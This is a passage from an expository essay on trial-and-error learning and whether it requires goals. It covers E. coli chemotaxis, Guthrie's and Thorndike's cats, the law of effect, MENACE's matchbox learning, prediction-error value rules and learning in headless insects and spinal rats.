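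The figure of 0.50 is probably too high, because it comes only from the 44 cells that detached. The published sequences cover 70 cells, and the other 26 were still attached when filming stopped, including one that had contracted 20 times after a single pulse. Across all 70 cells, detachment followed only about one in four contractions. On either count, the cells were no more likely to detach after a third contraction than after a first. This fits only part of Jennings's reading. The milder responses do tend to come before contraction, as he said, but repeated failure does not seem to make the cell switch from contracting to detaching.

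### How *E. coli* swims towards food

Jennings thought that bacteria used trial and error too, but they were too small for him to see how they turned. Biologists have since worked out the mechanism in detail for *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. It is only one or two thousandths of a millimetre long, too short to detect a useful difference in concentration between its two ends. It therefore finds food by comparing concentrations over time, not between its sides as Loeb's theory would require.

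An *E. coli* cell has several long filaments called flagella, each turned by its own rotary motor. When all the motors turn counter-clockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line. This movement, called a run, typically lasts about a second. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then starts a new run in a roughly random direction. In water that is the same everywhere, this alternation produces only a random walk, as the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* explains.

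Food changes how often the cell tumbles. Receptors on the cell's surface bind certain chemicals, such as the amino acid aspartate. Inside the cell, the receptors control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate attached drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. When aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the current run lasts longer. In experiments for a Caltech thesis on *E. coli* chemotaxis, cells tethered to a surface by one flagellum responded to a puff of chemical within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on average.

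With this mechanism alone, a cell in rich broth would almost never tumble, and it would swim straight past the best places. But other enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them. Extra methyl groups make CheA more active, which cancels out the effect of a steady concentration. Because this adjustment takes a few seconds, the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a moment ago, while the binding reflects the concentration now. If the cell is swimming into more aspartate, there are too few methyl groups for the present concentration, so CheA stays less active and the run continues. If the cell is swimming into less, there are too many, so CheA becomes more active and the cell tumbles sooner.

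A simple example shows why this is enough. Imagine a cell that can move only up or down a gradient, at 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second, and that is equally likely to go either way after each tumble. Suppose that its runs last 1.5 seconds on average when it is going up and 1 second when it is going down. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. An average upward run covers 30 micrometres and an average downward run covers 20. One of each takes 2.5 seconds and leaves the cell 10 micrometres higher, so its net drift, ignoring the time it spends tumbling, is 4 micrometres a second. In general,

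drift = speed × (*up* − *down*) / (*up* + *down*),

where *up* and *down* are the average lengths of the runs in seconds. If they are equal, the cell gets nowhere on average.

At this rate the cell would need about 250 seconds to climb one millimetre, compared with 50 for a cell that could steer. But this method doesn't require the cell to detect which way is up. Each new direction is random, and the cell adjusts only how long it moves in that direction.

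### Trial and error as control

The American control theorist William Powers and the psychologist Richard Marken argued that this is a control process. Their paper, subtitled "Trial and Error as a Control Process", was later reprinted by Marken in *Mind Readings*. On their theory, an organism acts to keep something it senses close to an internal standard. *E. coli* senses how fast the concentration is changing. If the change falls short of the standard, the cell tumbles sooner, and it keeps doing so until it happens to head in a better direction.

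*E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003) describes a computer game that puts a person in the bacterium's position. A dot moves across the screen towards or away from a circle, and the player can only tap the space bar, which sends the dot in a new random direction. Players quickly learn to tap again at once after a bad turn and to wait after a good one, and they always reach the circle.

Powers used the example against reinforcement theory, which developed from Thorndike's law of effect. No tap or tumble has a reliable result. A tumble that pointed the cell towards food this time may point it away next time, so a cell that tumbled more often after each lucky tumble would get lost. Powers concluded that the organism selects among the consequences of its acts, contrary to reinforcement theory, in which the consequences determine which acts are repeated.

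This seems right about how the bacterium finds its way, but it is weaker as an objection to Thorndike. His law concerned what a cat carries over from one trial to the next, and *E. coli* does not get better at climbing gradients with practice. The two accounts could both be true, since they describe different things.

The control reading brings out a likeness between the bacterium and the puzzle-box cat. Like the cat, and unlike a torpedo, *E. coli* gets no indication of which way to turn and detects only that things are getting worse. But this likeness does not make the bacterium's goal any more like a desire. Powers himself noted that the same procedure can solve sets of equations on a computer, and that he had used it on problems with as many as 50 variables.

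### Learning and expectation

*Paramecium* and *E. coli* vary their direction, detect whether conditions have improved or worsened, and adjust their movement accordingly. Jennings thought that all trial and error requires some such way of distinguishing error. It is much less clear that single cells learn anything lasting from their trials.

Jennings believed that an irritated *Stentor* soon went back to its first, mild response, although he admitted that nobody had properly measured how long the change lasted. Early in the twentieth century, Day and Bentley put Paramecia into a tube so narrow that they had difficulty turning round, and the cells turned faster with repeated trials. In a later version with a wider tube, Paramecia became faster at escaping by swimming down and out, much as Cat 12's escape times fell. But Gershman and colleagues report that in a similar experiment with *Stentor*,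 the cells swam downwards more and more often even when the way out was at the top. The *Stentor* may have been changing how they swam for a reason unrelated to escape.

The psychologist Beatrice Gelber found better evidence of learning in the 1950s. She repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats, into a culture of the cells. Afterwards more of them clung to a clean wire than before, which did not happen if the wire had been clean throughout. She later reported that the effect could last up to 12 hours. Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, suggested that the bacteria had made the cells more likely to cling to surfaces, perhaps by releasing substances into the water. Gershman and colleagues may well be right that Gelber's critics dismissed her too quickly. Even so, her cells would have learned to associate a wire with food, rather than learning which of their own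 movements works.

The evidence that these cells act on an expected outcome is weaker still. Jennings described *Didinium*, a hunting cell that feeds on *Paramecium* by pressing its mouth against the prey and boring in. It did the same to water plants, other Didinia, and the walls of the dish, where he saw dozens apparently trying to pierce the glass. A hunter that expected a meal might make that mistake once or twice, but *Didinium* seems to try to bore into almost any solid thing it meets.

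The chemistry of *E. coli* is known well enough to show more directly that the cell needs no representation of the food ahead. Its receptors detect the current concentrations of certain chemicals, and methyl groups on the receptors keep a trace of the concentrations over the last few seconds. The cell would swim up a gradient of these chemicals in exactly the same way if it led to no food.

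## Does trial and error require telling success from failure?

*E. coli* can find food without expecting any, but it does respond differently when conditions get worse. That suggests a more modest claim about trial and error. Perhaps an animal that works this way need not foresee anything, as long as it can tell an attempt that worked from one that didn't. If it can do that, it seems to have at least the beginnings of a goal. The argument for this has four premises:

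1. In trial and error, some results end an attempt or keep it going, and others lead to a new one.
2. So the two kinds of result must differ in some way.
3. That difference must register inside the animal.
4. Whatever registers it applies a standard, so the results are successes and failures for the animal, and not only for someone watching it.

The first two premises seem almost too obvious to dispute. The last is a much stronger claim, and it is the one that matters for goals.

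### Jennings's version of the argument

Jennings made much of this argument in 1904. He wrote that the method of trial and error "implies some way of distinguishing error", and that the problem was to explain how the organism does this. *Paramecium* backs away from both heat and cold, and also when it enters a strong solution of some chemicals or leaves a weak one. These conditions have no obvious chemical or physical property in common. The only common factor Jennings could find was that, with some exceptions, they are bad for the organism.

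But that is a biologist's description of the errors, which the cell cannot use. Jennings therefore proposed that all these agents produce the same physiological state inside the cell, which leads to the reaction. He called this state the "organic analogue of pain", a term he borrowed from the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. He did not claim that the cell feels anything. He argued that pain is needed to explain both why a burnt child draws back its hand and why *Paramecium* reacts, or to explain neither.

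The inference that heat and salt produce a single shared state is doubtful, because they could act through separate routes inside the cell that share only the last step, the reversal of the cilia. In that case, nothing in the cell would correspond to error in general.

Jennings also noticed that an organism may not need to detect both success and failure. *Paramecium* only has to detect trouble, because when it succeeds it keeps swimming. An *Amoeba* floating in open water only has to detect success. It sends out projections in every direction, and when one of them touches something solid and sticks, the cell withdraws the rest, even though nothing around them has changed. A starfish on its back stretches out the tube feet of all its arms. Once one or two arms have gripped the ground, the others stop, and the attached arms turn the body over. If every arm kept pulling, the starfish could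 not right itself.

Some animals start a new attempt even when the last one had no bad result. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, stretches out in one direction, contracts after a minute or two, and stretches out in another, even when nothing disturbs it. So the first premise is slightly too strong. Trial and error does not require failure to prompt the next attempt, as long as success ends the series.

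With that change, Jennings accepted the first three premises, but it is harder to say whether he accepted the fourth. He called the errors errors "from the standpoint of the general interests of the organism", but he himself listed those interests as normal functioning, survival and offspring. He also warned in a footnote that he defined his mental terms by behaviour. "Perception" of a stimulus, for instance, meant only that the organism reacted to it.

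### Guthrie's last movement

In the American psychologist Edwin Guthrie's theory of learning, success itself plays no part. He held that an animal links a movement to whatever it senses at the time, that a single pairing is enough, and that a later movement in the same situation replaces an earlier one. Appalachian State University's *Guthrie's Learning Principle* quotes his preferred wording of the principle, from 1952, and his remark that it does not mention reinforcement or pleasant effects.

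Suppose a cat in a puzzle box bites a bar. The bar doesn't give, so the cat stays in the box and soon does something else, which replaces biting as the last thing it did there. Eventually it leans on a pole, the door opens, and it walks out. Leaning on the pole remains the last thing it did in the box, because it is no longer there to do anything else. When the experimenter puts it back, it leans on the pole again. *Learning Movements by Association without Reinforcement* (Lewis, 2021) quotes Guthrie's 1939 summary that all escape or reward does is "protect the learning from being unlearned".

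Food works the same way on this theory. Guthrie, in *Tolman on Associative Learning* (1937), discussed hungry rats that had learned to pull in a pan of food by a string, eventually from half a metre away. The experimenters had started by drawing the pan away while the rat was eating, so that it grabbed and pulled. Guthrie thought they had simply induced the rat to pull while it was hungry and looking at a string. If it then ate its fill, its hunger disappeared, so no other movement could replace pulling as its response to being hungry and seeing a string. It would pull again weeks later when it was hungry and faced a string. But if the string were so long that the rat gave up, whatever it did next would replace the pulling.

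Guthrie's theory does not contradict the first two premises. A movement that opens the door has a different result from one that doesn't, because it changes the animal's situation. But the theory doesn't require that result to be good for the animal. Taken alone, it implies that a cat would retain its last movement just as well if the door opened onto a cold bath as if it opened onto fish. It also implies that the cats that failed to escape, which Thorndike lifted out unfed, should have learned whatever they were doing when his hand came in.

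Lewis simulated cats on a computer to test whether such a simple theory could work. Each cat moves north, south, east or west on a 20-by-20 grid, and each square stores the last move the cat made from it. When the cat returns to a square, it repeats that move, and in a new square it picks a move at random. One square is the exit, and reaching it ends the trial.

In this form the cats nearly always got stuck going round in circles, a problem Guthrie seems never to have noticed. Lewis therefore made them ignore the stored move 5 per cent of the time and choose at random instead. The median number of moves to escape, over 50 cats, then fell from about 19,000 on the first trial to between 125 and 435 on the later ones, compared with 34 for the shortest route.

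The times fall because the stored moves cannot take the cat in a loop. Let *t*(*s*) be the moment at which the cat last left square *s* on a trial that ended in escape. The stored move took it from *s* to a neighbouring square *s′*, which it must have left later, so *t*(*s′*) is greater than *t*(*s*). A cat that follows the stored moves therefore passes through squares with later and later times, so it can never return to a square it has already crossed and must end up at the exit. The second trial drops all the loops of the first, and any loops it does contain come from new random moves. This happens without anything in the cat marking the escape as good.

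Real cats end up more efficient than these. In a second version, Lewis added two repairs. If a stored move would take the cat straight back to the square it has just left, the cat replaces it with a random one. The cat can also swap the two moves that make up a corner, so that east, south, west becomes south, east, west. The last two moves then cancel out, and the first repair can remove them. The median cat was taking the shortest route by its eleventh escape. This version still has no reward, although the first repair is arguably a small error detector, since it responds to a step that would undo the one before.

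Lewis also found a flaw in Guthrie's reasoning. Escape protects the last movement only until the next trial, when the cat is back in the box and can replace it. In the first set of models, the last five moves before escape recurred on about 13 of 30 trials, while five-move sequences ending 40 moves earlier recurred on 17. A late sequence is less likely to recur because an earlier random move often sends the cat along another route. Guthrie had predicted the opposite and believed his experiments with real cats had confirmed this prediction.

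### What Guthrie's cats were doing

Guthrie and his colleague George Horton used a puzzle box with a transparent wall and an upright pole. When a cat pressed against the pole, a door opened and the cat could get food. Their film of the experiment, *Cats in a puzzle box* (1938), shows each cat settling into its own way of pressing. Their 1946 book included drawings, made from film frames, of the cats at the moment they moved the pole. As Lewis says, many of one cat's poses are strikingly alike and differ a good deal from another cat's. Guthrie's theory predicts this if each cat is repeating its own last movement. Guthrie and Horton had so little interest in escape times that they did not report them.

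But cats often rub against upright objects, especially when a person is nearby. In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard argued in the journal *Science* that Guthrie and Horton had filmed cats greeting the people watching them. The cats Moore and Stuttard tested rubbed against a rod only when they could see a person, even though rubbing opened no door and earned no food.

Imada, Tsukahara and Imada (1987), in *An Experimental Study of Rod-Touching Behavior in Cats*, reached the same conclusion with four cats. One often rubbed its head and flank against the rod when an observer was present, but not when she was absent. Another played with the rod using its forepaws but did most of its rubbing on the front wall. The other two sat still in a back corner. When the observer changed position, the first two cats moved to stay as close to her as they could. Only one of the four behaved quite as Guthrie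 and Horton had described, so the study is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the earlier result.

The reinterpretation removes Guthrie's best evidence but doesn't refute his theory, which could still be right about movements that are not greetings. It also doesn't explain why his cats gradually dropped most of their needless movements. It is a bigger problem for the first premise, or at least for careless uses of it. Morgan had doubted that his terrier was trying to get out when it first put its head through the bars. Similarly, if Guthrie's cats were rubbing as a greeting, the rubs that didn't open the door were not failed attempts to open it.

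### Scoring from outside

Escaping changes nothing inside one of Lewis's first model cats. The program ends the trial and leaves the stored moves as they were. The reasoning about times applies to whichever square ends the trial. If the program had ended trials in the north-east corner, the same cats would have learned to go there. A learner can therefore vary its movements, stop, and get much faster over repeated trials without registering success, so the third premise is false as stated.

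A person can also do the scoring. The matchbox machine learns to play noughts and crosses because its operator adds and removes beads by hand. Natural selection sorts good responses from bad ones in a somewhat similar way, over generations. Hill and colleagues discuss variations in the chemical signal that starts blood clotting. Selection will tend to remove a variation that makes clotting unreliable because the animals that carry it leave fewer descendants, and no cell has to register that clotting went badly.

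In Thorndike's box Z, he opened the door himself whenever the cat licked itself, but he didn't directly change how often it licked. On most theories of learning, being freed had some effect on the cat's nervous system that made licking more likely. When an operator adjusts the learner directly, the difference between success and failure may register only in the operator. If the operator counts as part of the learning system, then that difference still registers inside the system.

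The third premise is hard to deny if it covers only animals that themselves stop or switch because of how an attempt turned out. A starfish's free arms, for example, stop searching when another arm has a grip, so some effect of that grip must reach them. But this shows only a causal link, and it leaves open what the effect is like.

### Whether the law of effect is circular

The fourth premise requires a standard for telling success from failure, and the obvious candidate is Thorndike's "satisfying state of affairs". Critics called the law of effect circular because Thorndike had defined this state by what the animal seeks and avoids.

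Leo Postman, an American psychologist who reviewed the history of the law in the 1940s, pointed out that a critic could reduce the definition to "The animal does what it does because it does it", though he conceded that this was probably not entirely fair. His serious objection was that an experimenter can usually find out what satisfies an animal only by seeing what it will learn to get. If the only evidence that fish satisfy the cat is that the cat learns to get fish, the satisfaction can't also explain the learning.

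In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), the American psychologist Paul Meehl replied by distinguishing two meanings of "circular". A definition is circular if it uses the term it is supposed to define. Defining a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens the responses just before it isn't circular in this sense, because one can measure the strength of a response without knowing anything about reinforcers. A proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion. Meehl knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the law of effect that way, and if the law were true by definition, psychologists would hardly be running experiments to test it.

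Meehl admitted a remaining worry that the law could never be shown to be wrong. Whatever an animal does, something changes afterwards, if only the feeling in its muscles. If the behaviour then becomes more frequent, one can always call that change the reinforcer.

To answer the charge of circularity, Meehl imagined a Martian scientist who has never felt a need or a satisfaction. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze, which at first turns left and right about equally often and eventually almost always turns right. Turning right leaves the rat near a green wall, with its body twisted to the right, in a box with knots in the wood. It also brings the rat closer to the North Pole, to a dynamo across the campus, and to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these consequences one at a time and finds that only the seeds make much difference. It can then predict that seeds will also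 strengthen other responses in other places. That prediction could be false, so a law built on it is not empty. Meehl's reply seems to succeed, though it doesn't show that every case of learning needs a reinforcer.

Ernest Hilgard, another American psychologist, defended Thorndike more directly in a 1948 passage that Meehl quotes. He argued that an experimenter can observe whether an animal seeks or avoids something without teaching it anything. The law of effect is then a further claim about what happens to the responses that came before that thing.

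The Martian's work also bears on the fourth premise. Meehl thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a physical property common to all rewards, much as Jennings could find none common to the errors he studied. Rewards are grouped by how animals respond to them, and the response depends on the animal's condition. On days when the rat's preference for the right turn broke down, it often didn't eat the seeds either, and the time since its last meal best predicted both. Because the effect of the same seeds varied with the rat's condition, the rat, unlike Lewis's model cat, helps determine what counts as a good result. But a hunger that allows seeds to strengthen a turn need not represent seeds, or having turned the right way.

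### Markers and mistakes

A signal can vary with success without being about success. Suppose a cat feels a draught whenever the door of its box opens, and the draught makes it repeat its last movement. The feeling of the draught would be a success signal, since it depends on whether the attempt worked and changes what the cat does next, but the cat would have registered only moving air.

Hill and colleagues argue that goal-directed action works in roughly this way throughout biology, with organisms starting and stopping their actions in response to markers. A marker for an object is a feature of the object, or something that regularly goes with it, that the organism could use to reach a goal concerning the object.

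Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets have no receptor for injuries, but they respond to a sequence of three amino acids that recurs along collagen, a large protein exposed when a blood vessel is damaged. Injuries vary enormously, but this sequence is always the same, which makes it easier to detect quickly. Markers also end feeding. The goal is to nourish the tissues, but food often takes hours to reach them, and an animal that kept eating until then would eat far too much. Instead, the stretching of the stomach and several hormones end the meal.

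A marker can be present without the thing it usually indicates. The same amino acids can appear on a fatty deposit in an artery with no wound, and the clot that platelets form there may block the artery. The young of some parasitic birds sing like the host's own chicks, so the host feeds them. Some harmful bacteria smell like food to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which approaches them and risks infection, although it can learn from experience to avoid the smell. In each case the action is a mistake, but neither the platelet nor the worm needs an internal state that represents its goal. If this is right, a result can be correct or incorrect even when the animal or system has no such state.

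The account depends on knowing what the goal is. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy argued in 1984 that Nagel, who identified goals from what a system does, would have to say that the immune system's goal is then to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infections, and that it attacks the wrong cells because their markers are indistinguishable from those on infectious cells. An immunologist would surely say the same. But Hill and colleagues take the standard for success from what keeps the animal alive, as some philosophers think we must for all such standards, and not from anything the immune system registers.

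In *Biological mistakes*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2026) formally define a mistake as an action that threatens the correct function of the system that performs it, in that system's environment, or of one of the system's parts, or of a larger system to which it belongs. They contrast this with a mere failure, which happens to an organism and is not something it does. For example, the dinosaurs made no mistake when the meteorite struck, and neither does an animal that starves because there is no food. A malfunction differs from both because it is a breakdown, through damage or disease, that leaves some part unable to do its job.

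A broody hen will sit on golf balls and try to hatch them. Oderberg and colleagues call this an unavoidable mistake, because hens can't tell eggs from golf balls well enough to do better. It isn't a malfunction, since healthy hens do it too, or a mere failure, since sitting on the balls is something the hen does. A squirrel that misjudges its jump to a bird feeder may be making an avoidable mistake, if it can learn to judge the distance.

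Not every unsuccessful try in trial and error seems to be a mistake in this sense. A cat that has never seen the box has no better option than to bite and claw at whatever is there, and a bite that doesn't open the door does it little harm. Biting the bars is much more plausibly a mistake on the twentieth trial, after pulling the loop has worked nineteen times.

### Error that the system itself can detect

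The hen mistakes the golf ball for an egg and doesn't find out. The American philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard argues that any theory of representation must explain how a system can detect its own errors, not only how an observer can detect them by comparing the golf ball with an egg. He reasons that animals learn from their errors, so at least some of them must be able to detect that they were wrong.

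An animal has no independent view of the world against which to check itself for errors. Bickhard's solution is that an internal state can indicate which further internal states an action should lead to. If the action leads to a different state, the system has evidence of its error from within. In the puzzle box, this would mean that the cat pulls the loop expecting to see an open door and sees a closed one. If instead the closed door merely sets off more clawing, the cat has a signal that accompanies failure, but it had no expectation that turned out to be wrong.

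Birdsong is a more convincing example of an internal standard than anything in the puzzle-box experiments. A young male zebra finch learns his song from his father and practises it thousands of times, with varying results. Hill and colleagues describe recordings from dopamine-releasing neurons in the young bird's brain. Dopamine is a chemical messenger involved in reward, and these neurons were more active after attempts that came closer to the father's song. The experimenters did not reward good attempts, so the bird's brain must have been comparing its own sounds with a memory of its father's song.

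Hill and colleagues expect to find something similar in nest building. A bird has to correct the shape of its nest before it can see whether its chicks survive, so it needs a standard it can apply to the half-finished structure. In zebra finches, the male brings most of the material and the female modifies his work. Hill and colleagues predict that she uses such a standard, but nobody has yet tested this.

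### How much the argument establishes

The original argument fails at the third premise, because a door, a program or an operator can sort successes from failures. A narrower version works. If an animal itself stops, switches or improves because of how its attempts turn out, then the results must affect the parts of it that control what it does next. One signal is enough, such as one for trouble in *Paramecium* or for a foothold in the starfish, because the absence of that signal can mark the other kind of result.

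This gives the animal a success signal, but it does not show that the signal represents success, that the animal had any outcome in mind, or that the standard is the animal's own. The fourth premise has to be established separately for each animal. There is good evidence of a stored standard in the zebra finch and none in *Paramecium*.

The puzzle-box cat is somewhere in between. Cat 12's falling escape times alone do not prove that it registered success, because the times of Lewis's model cats fell too, and those cats registered nothing. It is still very likely that being free, or being fed, did something to Cat 12 that being stuck did not, since hunger and food make such a difference to what real animals learn.

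## Learning from results without foresight

If being fed changed something in Cat 12, that change may be all the cat needed to learn. Suppose a cat keeps a kind of score for each thing it can do in the box. The score rises when the act turns out well and falls when it turns out badly, and the cat mostly does whatever has the highest score. Such a cat does not have to think of fish before it claws at the loop, or know that the loop has anything to do with the door. Thorndike's law of effect was a similar idea, but it was too vague for anyone to calculate its implications. Later versions are exact enough to run on a computer, or in a stack of matchboxes, and they reproduce much behaviour that looks purposeful.

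### Hull's theorems

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, argued in 1936 that purposive behaviour follows from a few mechanical principles. *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* tries to prove this by deriving thirteen theorems from six postulates, none of which mentions purpose or consciousness. Under the two most relevant postulates, a reaction that occurs close in time to something like eating becomes more strongly linked to whatever the animal sensed at that moment, and a reaction that leads to no such event grows weaker.

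A cat may have a strong tendency to bite the bars and a weaker one to claw at the loop. It bites first. Failure weakens the tendency to bite, but it is still the stronger one, so the cat bites again. After several failures the tendency to bite becomes the weaker one, and the cat switches to the loop, although nothing around it has changed. Clawing gets it the fish, which strengthens the tendency to claw. The tendency to bite partly recovers with time, so the cat may go back to biting for a while, but the recovery is never complete, and eventually clawing remains the stronger tendency. Hull thus derived persistent error, a spontaneous change of tactics and lasting success from changes in the strength of two tendencies.

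He also derived a prediction that nobody had yet tested. Under his postulates, when one reaction fails, others that are active at the time grow weaker too. If a cat's tendency to claw was weak to begin with and it bites for long enough, it may give up without ever trying to claw, which would have freed it.

Hull wanted to keep the idea of expectation, though. He thought that part of an animal's reaction to food, such as salivating, could occur before the food arrived. The sensations this produced could become linked to the acts that led to the food, and help cause them. Hull believed this early, partial reaction was "the physical basis of expectation, of intent, of purpose, and of guiding ideas". He defined success as the moment when the full reaction follows the partial one. If the experimenter substitutes another food, the full reaction can't follow, and the animal may refuse food it would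 normally eat. Monkeys had done this when the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh secretly swapped their reward.

So Hull's complete system is more a theory of how something like foresight could arise from links between stimuli and reactions than a theory of learning without foresight. The modern version is simpler because it keeps the changing strengths but drops the anticipatory fragment.

### The value of clawing at a loop

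In the modern version, each act in each situation has a stored value, which changes after every attempt:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result can move the value. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, point out that the equation is the same as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a classic rule for Pavlovian conditioning, applied to an animal's own acts.

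Suppose a cat has a learning rate of 0.2, the fish is a reward of 1, and clawing at the loop starts with a value of 0. On the first escape the prediction error is 1, so the value rises to 0.2. On the second the error is 0.8, so the value rises by a fifth of that, to 0.36. The third escape brings it to 0.488. After *n* escapes the value is 1 − 0.8^*n*, or about 0.89 after ten. If the cat claws at the loop after three successes and gets nothing, the error is −0.488 and the value falls to 0.39.

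A second rule turns values into behaviour. Enquist and colleagues make the chance of each act proportional to *e*^(*βv*), where *v* is the value of the act and *β* sets how strongly values affect choice. At first every act has a value of 0, so the cat is equally likely to try any of them. With *β* at 5 and clawing at 0.488, the cat is about 11 times as likely to claw at the loop as to try any one act still valued at 0. The useless acts become rare but never quite disappear, so the cat can still discover something better. Its learning therefore includes the variation, selection and improvement that make up full trial and error.

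An observer who could read every number stored in the cat's head would learn which act it favoured and how strongly, but not that the reward was fish. A saucer of milk worth 1 would have produced the same series of numbers, and so would escape itself, if being free were worth 1 to the cat. A reward of 2 on half the trials would eventually give a value that hovered around 1.

Such a cat does expect something, in a sense, because the value works as a forecast of how good the result will be. But the forecast is only of an amount. To represent a goal, the cat would have to represent the result itself, such as the fish or being outside.

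### Michie's matchboxes

In 1961 the British computer scientist Donald Michie built MENACE, a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses. Its whole memory consisted of coloured beads in matchboxes, which anyone could inspect. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes it as a trial-and-error device. MENACE always moved first, and each of its 287 boxes stood for one position that the opening player could face, with rotations and mirror images counted as the same position. Each colour of bead in a box stood for a possible move. To find the machine's move, the operator took the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it forward. The first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front determined the move.

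The box for the opening move held four beads for each of the three distinct moves, a corner, a side and the centre. The boxes for the machine's second, third and fourth moves held three, two and one beads of each colour, respectively. If the machine won, the operator added three beads to each box it had used, in the colour that had come up from that box. After a draw the operator added one such bead to each box, and after a defeat the operator removed the bead that had determined each move.

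Suppose MENACE opens on a side square and wins. The opening box now has seven beads of that colour out of 15, so the chance of the same opening rises from 33 to 47 per cent. After a defeat, it would have three out of 11, or 27 per cent. The chances change much faster for late moves. If a box for the fourth move contains three beads of different colours, a win raises the chance of repeating the chosen move from one in three to two in three, while a defeat removes that move for good. Michie designed it this way because the last moves before a defeat are the most likely to have caused it.

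MENACE relies on its operator to recognise a win. The operator sees three noughts in a row on the board and adds the beads. Nothing in the boxes represents three in a row or winning. An operator who added beads after defeats would train the same boxes to lose. Michie also chose how to rate the results, counting a draw against a human opponent as good and a win as exceptionally good.

Michie also had a computer simulate the machine, with the program playing both sides. When both sides learned, they played at close to expert level after a few hundred games. He then changed the scoring so that the program compared each result with a weighted average of its past results. A draw now counted as a success for a player that usually lost and as a failure for one that usually won. This comparison is effectively a prediction error. People still decided that a win was worth more than a draw, but the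 program's own record determined which results were good enough to reward.

### Sequences that look planned

MENACE's operator could reward every move in a game after it ended, but an animal has nobody to do this. Thorndike's box K required three separate acts, and only the last opened the door. Under the simple update rule, the first two would never gain any value, because no reward follows them directly.

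Enquist and colleagues solve this with conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. A dog that often hears a click before it gets food will learn to do things just to hear the click. In their model, every act and every situation acquires a learned value, and an act gains value from both the reward it brings and the learned value of the situation it leads to. In box K, the situation with only one fastening left soon gains value because fish so often follows. Undoing the second fastening leads to that situation, so this act gains value too, and then so does undoing the first.

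They tested the model on self-control, which many researchers attribute to more than associative learning. Their simulated animal could take a reward of 1 at once, or lose 0.2 by waiting and then take a reward of 5. At first it mostly took the small reward. Occasionally it happened to wait and then take the larger one, which gave the situation after waiting a value of its own. From then on, reaching that situation rewarded waiting, and the animal gradually stopped taking the small reward. Someone who saw only the trained animal might well conclude that it waited because it expected the larger reward.

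The same model gives a simple account of frustration. When food fails to appear, many animals search for it or become aggressive, as if they had expected it. In the model, the missing food produces a negative prediction error. Enquist and colleagues suggest that evolution could have made such an error increase the chance of aggression.

The animal in the model has to stumble on the good sequence before it can learn it, and it must be able to tell situations where waiting is worthwhile from those where it isn't. It also starts with built-in values for things like food and injury. Enquist and colleagues conclude that associative learning with such inborn help may be enough to explain how efficient behaviour develops in most, if not all, non-human animals. They support this by showing that their learning rules approximate dynamic programming, a standard mathematical method for finding the best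 course of action. This is a good argument for what the rules can achieve given enough experience, but it does little to explain how an animal could get something right on the second try.

Learning can also work with less information than this. Shah and Gurney (2014), in *Finding minimal action sequences with a simple evaluation of actions*, simulated learners on a grid of 12 by 12 squares whose only feedback was whether they had reached the goal. Long and short routes earned the same credit. Each success made every move on the route more likely, especially those near the end. The learners still found the shortest route and kept to it for a long time. If training went on for too long, unnecessary moves returned, because routes with detours also succeeded. Shah and Gurney therefore think that in animals some other process must weaken the learning signal once the outcome becomes predictable.

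### Learning without a brain

A simulation can show that a mechanism would work, but not that any animal has it. Experiments on animals that have lost the use of their brains come closer to showing that one does. In *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects*, Horridge (1962) hung up headless cockroaches and locusts and gave one leg regular electric shocks while the foot was below a certain height. Over about half an hour, the insects held the leg up for longer and longer, and so received fewer shocks.

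Shocks alone might make an insect raise its leg, so Horridge wired a second headless insect into the same circuit. This insect, called a yoked control, received every shock the first one did, whatever its own leg was doing. After 40 to 45 minutes he separated the two, so that each received a shock only when its own leg dropped. The first insects then received fewer shocks than their partners, especially at the start. The difference also appeared when he trained one leg and tested a leg on another segment. Horridge concluded that the nerve cord could associate the position of a leg with a shock without the brain.

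Several researchers tried the same with rats after cutting the spinal cord. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes the set-up and an objection to it. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free. When one leg drops, a wire on the paw touches salt water and completes a circuit, and a shock to a leg muscle jerks the leg up again. (The rat feels no pain, because the cut has severed the nerve fibres that would carry the signal to its brain.) Russell Church and a colleague pointed out that purely mechanical legs could also produce a difference between this rat and its yoked partner. Whenever the first rat's leg touches the water, the shock lifts it straight out. If the yoked rat's leg drops first, it hangs in the water until the other rat's leg drops too. The yoked rat's leg therefore spends more time in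 the water, even if neither rat learns anything.

Grau and his colleagues answered this by measuring how long the rat held its leg up each time. For each minute, they divided the seconds the leg spent out of the water by the number of lifts plus one. A rat with six seconds in the water and eight lifts scores 54 / 9, or 6 seconds. If it later spends two seconds in the water and lifts its leg once, it scores 58 / 2, or 29 seconds. If the response were mechanical, the lifts would not get longer with training. If anything, the rat in control should score lower than its yoked partner, because it receives its shocks at the moments that make it lift more often. But the scores of the rats in control rose steadily over the session, and those of the yoked rats did not. This held only for moderate shocks. Rats soon stopped responding to very weak ones, and very strong ones made them behave just as the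 mechanical account predicts.

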